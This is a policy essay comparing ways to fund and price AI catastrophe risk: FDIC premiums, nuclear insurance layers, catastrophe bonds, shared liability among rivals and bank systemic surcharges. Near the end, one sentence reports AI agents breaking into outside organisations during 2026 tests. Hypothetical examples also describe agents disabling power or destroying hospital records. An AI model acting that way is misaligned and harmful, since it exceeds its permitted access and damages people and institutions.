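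| Bank's capital | Healthy | Some concern | Substantial concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Adequately capitalised | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Less than adequate | 29 | 30 | 31 |

The FDIC based premiums on both examiners' judgement and capital ratios because examiners learned things that did not appear in a bank's accounts, while a capital ratio gave a weak bank a clear target to meet for a lower premium. An AI regulator could likewise base charges on inspectors' judgement and a few safeguards that developers can verify for themselves.

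Premiums for the best and worst banks differed by only eight cents per $100 of deposits, or $800,000 a year on $1 billion. A bank that could earn an extra 0.1 per cent by making riskier loans with that $1 billion would gain $1 million, more than the higher premium would cost it even if it fell from the best group to the worst.

Garnett and colleagues report that the FDIC knew the gap was too narrow to reflect the difference in risk. Most banks were in the best group, so the FDIC could refill the fund only by charging that group a high rate. It also feared that heavy premiums would push weak banks into failure, which the fund would then have to pay for. A charge on AI developers could have the same problem if the riskiest developer were also short of money.

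Once the fund had recovered, the FDIC cut its rates for banks to between 4 and 31 cents in 1995 and between 0 and 27 cents from January 1996. Congress then barred it from charging healthy banks while the fund held at least 1.25 per cent of insured deposits. For almost ten years, more than 95 per cent of insured institutions paid nothing.

Banks still had some incentive to limit risk. Falling from the best group to the worst now added $2.7 million to a bank's charge on $1 billion of deposits, up from $800,000. But a bank that stayed in the best group could take more risk, or double its deposits, without paying more. FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter in the agency's history of the 2008 crisis, records that the fund fell from 1.33 per cent of insured deposits at the end of 1996 to 1.21 per cent ten years later, because deposits grew faster than the fund.

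Congress lifted the restriction in 2006, too late for the fund to grow much before the crisis. Twenty-five banks failed in 2008 and 140 in 2009. That year the FDIC raised every bank's rate by seven cents, imposed a special charge of $5.5 billion and collected $45.7 billion of future premiums early. The fund still ended the year $20.9 billion in deficit. These charges fell on banks when they could least afford them, after most had paid nothing while they were prosperous.

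This history is good evidence of how politics and revenue needs can distort a risk-based premium, but it doesn't show whether the premiums made banks more careful.

### A levy on what banks owe

The special charge in 2009 worked like a levy on bank debt. The FDIC charged five cents per $100 of a bank's assets minus its core capital, a base roughly equal to what the bank owed. It had first planned to charge 20 cents per $100 of the usual base, which was mostly domestic deposits. Large banks rely less on such deposits, so the change of base made them pay a larger share. In 2011, at the direction of Congress, the FDIC adopted a similar base for its regular premiums.

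In theory, a levy on debt encourages banks to borrow less and use more capital, which is their owners' money. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital. At five cents per $100 of debt, it pays $46 million. If it replaces $2 billion of debt with capital, the levy falls by $1 million. But if capital costs one percentage point more than borrowing, the switch costs the bank $20 million a year. A levy this small would raise money without giving the bank much reason to replace debt with capital.

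Like an unweighted capital ratio, it would also ignore how risky the bank's assets were. Similarly, a tax of a fraction of a per cent on AI developers' revenue could pay for a regulator or start a compensation fund, but would rarely make a developer abandon a profitable product.

### Three layers of nuclear cover

Electricity companies were at first largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 broke this deadlock by making insurance compulsory, directing claims to a single responsible party and promising government help with the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the present arrangement:

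| Layer | Who pays | Approximate amount | When they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million | After an accident, from premiums collected every year |
| Second | All nuclear operators | $13 billion | Only after an accident larger than the first layer |
| Third | Government | Losses above that | After the first two layers run out |

The second layer is retrospective premiums, which operators owe only after a large accident. If the damage were $8 billion, private insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would share the other $7.5 billion. If that were split equally among 100 reactors, it would be $75 million per reactor, including reactors a thousand miles from the accident. If the damage were $30 billion, the first two layers would cover $13.5 billion and leave the government with $16.5 billion.

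Each operator may have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful. Congress created this layer in 1975, but the possible bill was not enough to make the operators police one another effectively. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that they formed no effective body to do so until after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted.

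### Inspections by insurers and rivals

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Plant operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) explains that the mutual requires its members to join the institute. When one plant owner ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of the company's two top executives.

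The private insurers work through a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants it covers and adds a surcharge to the premiums of those that do badly. Its ratings broadly agree with the regulator's reports and with the institute's safety index.

The insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government. A 1981 study worked backwards from their premiums and found that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government-commissioned estimate was one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents concluded that the insurers were closer to the truth.

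This is encouraging evidence that insurers can price a rare danger with few past losses, but much weaker evidence that insurers made nuclear plants safer. Three Mile Island happened despite the pool's inspections, and nobody can know how many similar accidents would have happened without them.

### Whether a government backstop is a subsidy

A government that promises to pay the largest losses from nuclear accidents gives the industry something of value. If accidents that exceed the private layers happen once in 10,000 years and cost the government $50 billion each, the promise is worth $5 million a year. If they happen once in 500 years, it is worth $100 million a year. Unless the operators pay that amount, taxpayers are subsidising nuclear power, and the subsidy makes it look cheaper than it is.

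*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the nuclear arrangement has earned the government a modest net profit. Anyone who insures against rare disasters makes a profit until one happens, so this does not settle whether the arrangement will make money in the long run.

The American federal backstop for terrorism insurance is more clearly a subsidy. Before September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, they excluded it or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The backstop brought insurers back into the market, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it a "straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it led to moral hazard.

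Trout's paper on nuclear liability proposes that AI developers face strict liability up to a cap and be required to carry insurance. He argues that the cap need not make developers careless, because they already cannot lose more than they own. If the law set the cap well above what they own and required insurance up to it, developers would bear more of the cost of the harm they cause than they do now.

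Trout also argues that raising the liability limit far beyond about $200 billion would only reduce AI activity, without making systems safer. But a developer should give up a system whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, and a limit on liability may keep that system profitable. Trout accepts this drawback partly because he expects AI to bring society large benefits that developers cannot charge for.

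### A fee that pays for safety research

Under the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which Trout proposed in another 2024 paper, the government would also take over developers' liability for a disaster. In return, developers would pay a compulsory fee on large training runs. The fee would depend on an expert survey using the Bayesian Truth Serum.

Because of that exchange, errors in the fee would matter more than errors in an ordinary levy, which leaves the developer liable. If the survey overlooked a safeguard, adding it would not reduce the developer's fees or future damages.

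Trout would spend the fees on AI-related programmes in the public interest, especially safety research. Developers have too little reason to pay for such research themselves because its results also help their rivals. He would therefore match their contributions through "quadratic financing", a formula that favours projects with several backers:

**total funding = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²**

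If one developer gives $4 million to a project, the formula gives a total of $4 million, so the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million, and the government adds $12 million. The formula therefore directs public money to research that is useful across the industry rather than to a single developer.

Developers could cheat the formula. A developer that secretly split its $4 million among four subsidiaries would also collect the $12 million. Developers could also agree to support each other's projects. Trout says the programme would need defences against both.

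Money spent on research is no longer available to compensate victims. Suppose developers paid $1 billion a year and a $100 billion disaster came after ten years. If the government had spent all the fees on research, taxpayers would have to pay the whole $100 billion. The programme is therefore closer to a corrective tax with a government promise to cover losses than to a compensation fund. It would be a good bargain only if the fees and the research made disasters much less likely.

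Trout would also write an expiry date into the law, or require developers to take on more of the risk over time, so that the programme did not outlast its purpose.

### Making rivals pay the remainder

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a scheme much like the second layer of nuclear cover. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He models the scheme on the state funds that pay the customers of failed insurers.

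In this invented example, a disaster causes $50 billion of damage and the developer responsible can pay $20 billion. Four rivals share the remaining $30 billion according to their riskiness. The last column shows what each company would save on average if a precaution cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent:

| Developer | Share of the remainder | Payment after the disaster | Average yearly saving from the precaution |
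|---|---|---|---|
| The one responsible | None | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Rival A | 40% | $12 billion | $60 million |
| Rival B | 30% | $9 billion | $45 million |
| Rival C | 20% | $6 billion | $30 million |
| Rival D | 10% | $3 billion | $15 million |

If the precaution costs $200 million a year, the developer responsible will not take it alone, because that developer would save only $100 million. But the precaution is worth $250 million to all five companies together. If the rivals contribute $120 million and the developer pays $80 million, all five can benefit.

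Such a deal would be hard to make. Each rival would prefer the other three to pay, and all of them would need to see enough of the developer's work to verify the precaution. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety practices, outside audits and shared safety tools, and suggests an exemption from competition law to let them do so. The nuclear industry's slow start is a reason to doubt that companies would act before the first disaster.

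Friedman's suggested formula for measuring riskiness also weakens the incentive. It uses computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values set during training) and revenue from AI. All three measure size, so, as with the nuclear indemnity fee, adding a safeguard would not lower a developer's share.

Friedman recognises that developers may become less careful if their rivals will help to pay. His main remedy is to make the developer that caused the harm spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. In the example, if that developer had to pay only the first $10 billion, the precaution would save it $50 million instead of $100 million.

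Driving a developer into bankruptcy is also dangerous, since a less careful company might buy its technology. Friedman therefore considers having the rivals pay before the developer goes bankrupt, as loans that it must repay. This would preserve some of its incentive if it survived long enough to repay them.

The scheme also depends on the rivals being able to pay. Rival D might not have $3 billion, and a disaster that frightened customers away from AI could weaken all four companies just as their bills arrived.

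### Catastrophe bonds and their triggers

Outside investors could supply money that doesn't depend on the developers' survival. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to raise money from investors for hurricane and earthquake losses, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI.

Suppose investors put $100 million into a company set up to issue the bond, which keeps the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return. If no specified disaster occurs before the bond ends, they get their $100 million back. If one does, some or all of the money goes towards the losses.

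AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year and would demand a return of 10 to 14 per cent because they would know so little about the risk. A developer would then pay $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of cover, against an average annual loss of $2 million. Five developers spending $10 million each could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even that would pay only a small part of a $50 billion loss.

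Each developer's yearly payment would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices. The size of the market would limit the effect. If all five developers halved their risk and their payments halved too, together they would save $25 million a year. That could pay for some extra testing, but not for a precaution costing hundreds of millions.

The contract also has to say exactly what counts as a disaster. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger:

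| Trigger | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | It shows who was responsible | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs | Payment can be quick | The chosen event may not match the harm |
| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of others' failures |

For example, a bond might pay when an AI agent cuts off electricity to a million homes. If an agent instead destroyed the records of a thousand hospitals, the bond would pay the victims nothing. One compromise is to move the money into a protected account when the measurable event occurs and release it after a court finds the developer liable.

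A hurricane has little effect on the stock market as a whole, but a serious AI disaster would probably push down the shares of AI companies. Many investors would then lose money on the bond and their other holdings at the same time. Some could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, though this would add to the cost of the bond.

AI Frontiers suggests that failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would be a warning that AI is more dangerous than developers assume. It might equally mean that investors could not understand the contract. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and that a bond cannot replace testing and auditing. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover.

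### Combining the layers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes combining several of these schemes. Leading developers would form a mutual to insure one another, with help from ordinary insurers. Catastrophe bonds could raise more money, and shared residual liability could make the rest of the industry pay when one developer can't. The government would cover losses that exceed this private coverage.

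In return for its promise, the government could require developers to pay premiums, improve their security and disclose more. It could also give private insurers summary scores from classified tests they cannot run themselves, such as tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

Leung and colleagues propose judging arrangements such as mutuals, bonds and government promises by which obstacle to insurance each one removes. These all increase the money available to pay claims, but none makes failures of a shared model independent, so the layers of cover still have to be large enough for many claims at once. Leung and colleagues do not yet specify how large each layer should be.

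### When insurers reduce risk

Shavell showed that insurance can make policyholders less careful if insurers cannot observe how careful they are. Trout's 2025 article examines when insurers do enough in practice to make their customers safer. He works for a firm that sells AI insurance, but he discusses failures as well as successes.

Insurers make the most effort when they have a few large customers. Industry insiders told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies covering more than about $100 million than to smaller ones. Inspecting one large oil company is also cheaper than inspecting thousands of small businesses. The pollution studies he cites fit this pattern, since insurance appears to have reduced catastrophic releases, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased small, frequent ones.

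An American study, one of the few to measure the size of the effect, found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 per cent safer. These drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so compulsory monitoring might achieve less.

Insurers can also cut their costs without preventing harm. Researchers studying cyber insurance found that insurers sometimes hire lawyers who help a customer keep damaging findings secret after an attack. This lowers the customer's liability but makes it harder for others to learn from the attack. Trout favours strict liability partly because evidence of carelessness matters less when a company has to pay whether or not it was careless.

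Insurers usually respond to a new danger by selling small policies and using the claims to work out what to charge. They can't do this with catastrophes, so they tend to exclude them, as many have begun to do with AI. Combining these approaches has been profitable in the cyber market. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out about 32 cents for every dollar they collected. They had priced their policies well enough overall, but those policies also excluded many of the worst losses.

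Insurers do badly with dangers they have not thought of. Life insurers had long planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. A government could help by requiring insurers to search for new kinds of AI disaster, even if nobody could yet estimate their probability.

Trout concludes that a general requirement to buy AI insurance would probably achieve little. If thousands of developers and deployers each had to buy about $100 million of cover, insurers would sell limited policies and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest developers would use captives, insurance companies they own, which would have little reason to challenge them.

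He would instead require only a few leading developers to carry insurance, of at least about $2 billion each, against a list of catastrophes. He would ban captive insurers and accept only financially strong ones. From his conversations with insurers, he expects them to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but to refuse much more than $500 million. Developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers pool their money.

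A mutual could draw on its members' expertise and send one developer's engineers to inspect another. But it would be very small. If five members each paid a premium of 10 per cent for $2 billion of cover, the mutual would collect $1 billion in its first year, half of one full claim. It would therefore need a large initial contribution from its members, or the right to demand more after a loss. The members might also agree to judge one another leniently and keep everyone's premium low. Trout hopes that requiring a high financial rating would prevent this.

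The legal scholars Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that insurers could refuse to cover developers that lacked particular safeguards, much as cyber insurers now require extra login checks. Insurers could also set premiums by a developer's size and the industries it serves. Such premiums would discourage excessive use, but like any charge based only on exposure, they would not reward developers for taking care.

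Trout considers a compensation fund with a fixed charge the worst arrangement. The American oil spill fund, for example, gets most of its money from a tax on each barrel, regardless of who produces it or how carefully. Victims can count on some payment, but the tax gives oil companies no reason to prevent spills. Trout thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict safety rules, and the same would be true of a flat levy on tokens.

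### Paying before or after a loss

In the example of the five developers, a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year would leave $30 billion unpaid. The rivals could cover the expected cost in advance by together paying $300 million a year into a fund, or they could pay nothing until the disaster happened.

If developers pay after a loss, nobody needs to estimate whether the yearly chance of that loss was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, because the bill depends on the actual damage. Developers can also use their money in the meantime. But an optimistic developer will give too little weight to the future bill, as in the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, and will have little reason to watch its rivals.

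An advance payment is harder to ignore because it appears in the accounts every year. Trout notes that nuclear operators began policing one another effectively only once they had experienced a major accident and started paying premiums upfront. Both happened at about the same time, so it is unclear from this episode which mattered more. The regulator also has to choose a probability in advance. If it chose 0.1 per cent in the example when the true probability was 1 per cent, the rivals would pay only $30 million a year.

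A fund would also take a long time to build. After ten years of payments of $300 million a year, it would hold $3 billion before interest, a tenth of what it might need. If no disaster had happened by then, developers would press the government to let them stop paying. Healthy banks did not have to pay once their deposit insurance fund reached its target in the 1990s, and the FDIC described the arrangement from 1996 as "pay-as-you-go". The FDIC now treats its target as a long-term minimum, so healthy banks keep paying after the fund reaches it. An AI fund could start with that rule.

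If a disaster came early, the fund could borrow from the government and repay the loan from later premiums. The FDIC has a government credit line of this kind. In 2009, Congress raised its limit from $30 billion to $100 billion, and temporarily to as much as $500 billion. The FDIC chose not to use it during the financial crisis and collected premiums from banks in advance instead.

It could do so because thousands of banks were still in business. An AI fund would have far fewer companies to collect from. If the developer responsible went bankrupt and one of its four rivals soon followed, only three would be left to repay the loan.

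## Charging for a developer's share of system-wide risk

Suppose two developers supply every AI model that businesses use. Developer A runs 80 per cent of deployments and Developer B runs 20 per cent, and each has enough spare computing capacity to run a quarter more deployments than it does now. If B's model fails, A can take over all of B's deployments. If A's model fails, B can take over only a sixteenth of A's deployments, so three-quarters of all deployments stop working.

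A charge on each developer's own exposure would bill A four times as much as B. But B's failure would leave nobody without a model, while A's could disrupt hospitals, shops and payment systems on the same day. Bank regulators address a similar difference between banks with a systemic surcharge, an extra capital requirement that rises with the damage a bank's failure would do to the rest of the financial system.

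### The surcharge on the largest banks

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee began to identify global systemically important banks, or GSIBs, and to require more capital of them than of other banks. Migueis and Peirce (2025), in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, set out how the Committee scores them. The score has five categories, each worth 20 per cent:

| Category | What regulators count |
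|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed by and to other financial firms, and securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, and help with issuing shares and bonds |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, and assets that are hard to value |
| Cross-border activity | Money owed by and to people and firms abroad |

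For each of the 12 indicators, regulators compare the bank with a group of 75 large banks:

**indicator score = (the bank's amount ÷ the group's total) × 10,000**

The bank's overall score is the weighted average of its indicator scores. A bank with 3 per cent of every total therefore scores 300. The surcharge then rises in steps:

| Score at which the step begins | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Extra capital on €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets |
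|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 per cent | €10 billion |
| 230 | 1.5 per cent | €15 billion |
| 330 | 2 per cent | €20 billion |
| 430 | 2.5 per cent | €25 billion |
| 530 | 3.5 per cent | €35 billion |

If the bank with a score of 300 has €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra €15 billion of capital. At a score of 330, it would need an extra €20 billion. The percentage is the same for all scores from 230 to 329, so a small increase in a bank's systemic importance usually doesn't raise its capital requirement.

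A score based on shares also can't show whether the whole industry has become more dangerous. If every bank doubled its derivatives, all the scores would stay the same. AI developers' scores would likewise stay the same if businesses came to rely on AI for ten times as many tasks and each developer kept its market share.

### The American version

The United States makes each of its eight GSIBs calculate a second score and applies whichever surcharge is higher. The second score replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from large investors who can soon demand it back. It also multiplies most of the bank's activities by fixed numbers instead of comparing them with other banks' current totals. According to *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, by Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, these numbers come from world banking totals for 2012 and 2013, and the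 method then doubles the result. The paper puts the average American surcharge at 2.7 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent under the Basel method.

Campbell and colleagues write for a trade body that represents large banks and wants lower surcharges, but their main complaint is fair. The numbers used to calculate a bank's score are fixed, so the score rises as the economy grows, even if the bank's place in the financial system doesn't change. A bank with a constant share of world banking would have seen its size score rise by 29 per cent.

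In March 2026 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, proposed to change this. Its *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) would lower the fixed numbers at once, then adjust them every year for inflation and economic growth. It would measure wholesale funding as an amount of money rather than as a ratio to the bank's risk-weighted assets. Banks would report yearly averages for some indicators that they now report for a single day. The surcharge would also rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). For the bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, crossing a threshold would then require €1 billion of extra capital instead of €5 billion.

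The smaller steps and the yearly averages would make the surcharge harder to game, but the rest of the proposal would mostly reduce it. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, a critical opinion piece on Risk.net, reports that the Federal Reserve projects the proposal would cut surcharge capital by 10 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for a simple update of the old numbers. Adjusting for economic growth would lower the scores further every year. If the Federal Reserve had made this adjustment from 2015, the fixed numbers would have fallen by 39.4 per cent by 2025.

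The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to publish the surcharge proposal together with two others that ease capital rules. Michael Barr, who voted against, called the changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the eight banks would save about $60 billion of capital (Schroeder, *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*, 2026). The changes were not final on 1 December 2026, when the vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected to finish them shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). The campaign group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of meeting bank chiefs in secret to shape the rules. The Federal Reserve replies that the suit is premature because the rules are pending (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026).

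An AI regulator could borrow the adjustment for economic growth. Suppose AI deployments grow tenfold while the economy grows by 5 per cent. A developer with a constant market share would keep the same score under the Basel method, even though society would depend on it far more. Dividing the developer's deployments by the size of the economy would instead raise its score to about 9.5 times its earlier level.

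### Whether banks changed what they do

The surcharge has two purposes. It requires a large bank to hold more capital, which makes the bank less likely to fail, and the prospect of a higher surcharge gives the bank a reason to become less important to the financial system. Migueis and Peirce, who work at the Federal Reserve, tested only the second.

If banks manage their scores, a bank just below a threshold should slow its growth to avoid crossing it. To test this, Migueis and Peirce compared the growth of each indicator at banks within about 5 per cent of a threshold with its growth at other banks. They used 276 yearly observations of 40 banks around the world between 2013 and 2021, leaving out banks whose scores were too low for the surcharge to affect them.

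There was little evidence that banks grew more slowly when they were close to a higher surcharge. Compared with themselves in other years, banks close to a higher surcharge expanded their securities held for trading or sale by 18.7 percentage points less. In comparisons between banks, the difference was only 5.2 points and could have been due to chance. For lending to other financial firms, the effect was clear between banks but weak within them. Growth in the overall score was only 0.9 percentage points lower near a threshold, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

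Six of the study's 48 estimates for individual indicators are statistically significant at the 10% level. If the surcharge had no effect and the tests were independent, about five would be significant by chance. Two of the six are too strong for chance to explain easily, but in one of those, banks that had just crossed a threshold grew faster, which may only mean that they had planned to expand.

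A smaller comparison of the eight American banks was also inconclusive. When the banks were close to a higher surcharge, they increased the securities they had issued by 20.3 percentage points more than at other times, whereas the theory predicts a smaller increase. The comparison had at most 40 observations, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Migueis and Peirce also cite studies that found a less useful response, in which banks cut their derivatives and some other activities at the end of the year, when regulators take the measurement. A developer could do the same if a regulator counted its deployments on a single day. Another study they cite found that less profitable banks shrank in response to higher surcharges, while profitable ones kept becoming more important to the system. A surcharge on AI might likewise restrain a struggling developer and leave the richest one as dominant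 as before.

This evidence gives little reason to expect a surcharge to reduce an industry's dependence on its largest firms. It does not show that the surcharge failed, however. The surcharge may have made large banks safer without making them smaller, and a test limited to behavior near the thresholds would not detect a bank that had steadily limited its growth for years.

### Taxing the links between firms

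A surcharge applies to a whole bank, whichever firms it deals with. Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner argued in 2017 that regulators would do better to change the pattern of links between banks by taxing each financial transaction according to how much systemic risk it adds. In their simulation, the surcharge was far less effective than this tax.

For example, a bank might be able to borrow €1 billion from either of two lenders. Dozens of other banks depend on the first lender, and almost none depend on the second. If the bank failed to repay, the damage would spread much further from the first lender. A tax of €2 million on the first loan and €200,000 on the second would lead the bank to choose the second lender. It would still borrow €1 billion, but its failure would affect fewer other banks.

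An AI regulator could tax links by charging a hospital more for choosing a model that its neighbouring hospitals already use. This would give the hospital a reason to choose another developer, whereas a surcharge on the dominant developer affects its customers only if the developer raises its prices. But the regulator would need to know which model every hospital uses and update the tax as hospitals switched.

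The simulation and the Federal Reserve study aren't directly comparable, because simulated banks react to a tax as the programmers assume, while the real banks could make their accounts look better and lobby for weaker rules. The argument for taxing links is good in theory, but no regulator has tested it on real firms.

### Measuring what a firm lacks in a crisis

The economists Acharya, Pedersen, Philippon and Richardson proposed a measure called systemic expected shortfall. It is the average amount by which a bank's capital would be below target in a crisis, which they define as a time when the banking system as a whole has less capital than it should. They estimate the measure partly from share prices.

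They derived a tax with two parts:

**tax = expected cost of the bank's own failure to the government + chance of a crisis × cost of each missing euro × systemic expected shortfall**

Suppose a bank should have €8 billion of capital but would have only €3 billion in a crisis. Its systemic expected shortfall is €5 billion. If a crisis has a 2 per cent chance of happening in a year, and each missing euro does 50 cents of damage to the economy, the second part of the tax is €50 million. Another bank might be just as likely to fail, but for reasons unconnected with the rest of the system. If it would still have its €8 billion in a crisis, it owes nothing under the second part.

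The economists estimate what a bank would lose in a crisis from how far its shares fall on the stock market's worst days and how much it has borrowed. This would work badly for AI. Google's share price, for example, depends on advertising as well as its models. More importantly, share prices reflect what shareholders can lose, and a judgment-proof developer's shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm.

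The idea of looking only at bad times is still useful. If one developer's agents fail during an attack that has already disabled every other model, the failure does more damage than it would if the others were working, because customers can't switch.

### Dividing a joint risk between two developers

The division of a charge between Developers A and B depends on whether their models fail together. Suppose each model has the same small chance of failing in a year, and a failure stops all of that developer's deployments. Let *a* and *b* be the two developers' shares of deployments, and let *c* be the correlation between their failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Apart from a factor that is the same for both, the developers contribute these amounts to the variance of the total loss:

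**A's contribution = *a*² + *a* × *b* × *c***

**B's contribution = *b*² + *a* × *b* × *c***

With shares of 80 and 20 per cent, a charge in proportion to these contributions would divide as follows:

| Correlation between the developers | A pays | B pays | A's charge per deployment, compared with B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 6% | 4 times as much |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 1.5 times as much |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | The same |

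The case for penalising size depends on how closely different developers' failures are linked, which nobody yet knows. If two models fail independently, moving a customer from the more widely used model, A, to the other, B, makes the worst failure smaller, so it is reasonable to charge A more per deployment. If they always fail together, the customer is no safer with B, and a penalty for size has no purpose.

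A charge on these contributions also rewards a small developer for building a model that fails independently of the others. Suppose the regulator sets the rate so that A pays $800 million and B pays $200 million if their models always fail together. If B rebuilt its model so that it failed independently, A would owe $640 million and B only $40 million. An ordinary charge per deployment would not fall for B.

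Variance is the right basis for a charge only if damage grows with the square of the share that fails, so that losing 80 per cent of deployments is 16 times as bad as losing 20 per cent. This could be roughly true of outages, since customers can switch models after a small failure but not after a large one. For false search summaries, a failure four times as large probably does only four times the damage, so a charge per deployment is already correct.

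A regulator concerned with compensation might look at the worst year in 1,000 instead. If each model independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, A would account for about 98 per cent of the loss in such years. If they always failed together, the split would again be 80:20.

### What a regulator could count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise this threshold because it could exclude a small model that is deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and include a large one that few institutions depend on. They also distinguish the failure of one widely used model from failures of several models that share data or designs.

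Their argument suggests counting critical deployments and common components. The bank score's substitutability category suggests adding a measure of how easily customers could switch. The details in this table are illustrations, since no regulator has tried them:

| Indicator | What the regulator might count | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical deployments | Hospitals, banks and power companies that could not work normally without the developer's models | Keeping a manual alternative ready |
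| Ease of switching | How many of them fail a drill in which they must change to another developer's model within a day | Common technical standards and spare computers |
| Common components | Data, safety filters and cloud services that the developer shares with its rivals | Independent suppliers |

The regulator could not use the bank formula unchanged. Three developers' models underlie over 80 per cent of deployments, so their average score would be about 2,700, while the highest step in the bank surcharge table above begins at 530. Shares are also a poor measure of the risk from common components. If every developer adopted the same safety filter, each developer's share of the filter's use might stay the same while the risk of a joint failure rose.

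Averaging the indicators could hide the risk from a specialist developer. A developer with 2 per cent of all deployments might supply the only model that emergency rooms use. Banking has similar specialists. Assets held for clients made up 77 per cent of one bank's score in the data that Migueis and Peirce used. An AI regulator could base the surcharge on a developer's highest indicator instead of the average, but this would charge every specialist more, including harmless ones.

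### Why firms spend too little on prevention

A second reason for a systemic charge is that failures can spread between organisations. Nagaraj and Lee model organisations whose AI agents can infect one another. When each organisation decides for itself, all of them spend too little on prevention, and each one's shortfall grows in proportion to the harm it could pass on to the others.

Suppose a company can buy units of prevention, the first for $1 million, the second for $2 million and so on. Each unit avoids $10 million of expected losses at the company and $15 million at others that its agents might infect. The company stops after ten units, because the eleventh would cost more than it saved the company. The best number for society is 25. If the company's agents could do twice as much harm to others, the best number would be 40, and the company's shortfall would double from 15 units to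 30.

A charge equal to the expected harm to others would close the gap, since each extra unit would then save the company $25 million. The charge has to fall when the company does more to prevent harm. The bank surcharge hardly does this, because a bank can lower its score by doing less of an activity but not by doing it more safely.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that a widely used model attracts attackers. An attack that works on A's model reaches four times as many deployments as one that works on B's, and it may take no more work to develop. It is therefore doubtful that the two models are equally likely to fail, as the two-developer example assumes. If failures were independent and A's chance of failing were 2 per cent and B's 1 per cent, A's share of the charge would rise from 94 to 97 per cent.

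The paper recommends limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong, because monitoring cannot remove the risk of a shared failure. A surcharge would be a mild way to do this, and a cap on market share a strict one. The banks' weak response to their surcharge counts in favour of a cap, but the paper's result on prevention is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show where to set one.

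### Whether a few large developers are safer

A penalty for size could increase risk if large developers are more careful than small ones. They might be, because a developer that serves most of the market can spread the cost of a $300 million safeguard over its many customers, while the same cost would ruin a developer with only a few. Inspectors can also watch three companies more closely than thirty. However, the agents that broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

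How much safer a large developer must be than smaller ones to offset its size depends on the type of harm. If one developer runs every deployment, has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year and would cause $100 billion of damage by failing, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. Suppose instead that two equal developers split the market and fail independently, and that damage grows with the square of the share that fails. Each failure then causes $25 billion of damage, and if each developer has a 1 per cent chance of failing, their combined expected damage is about $500 million a year. Splitting the market therefore reduces expected damage unless each smaller developer fails more than about twice as often as the single large one.

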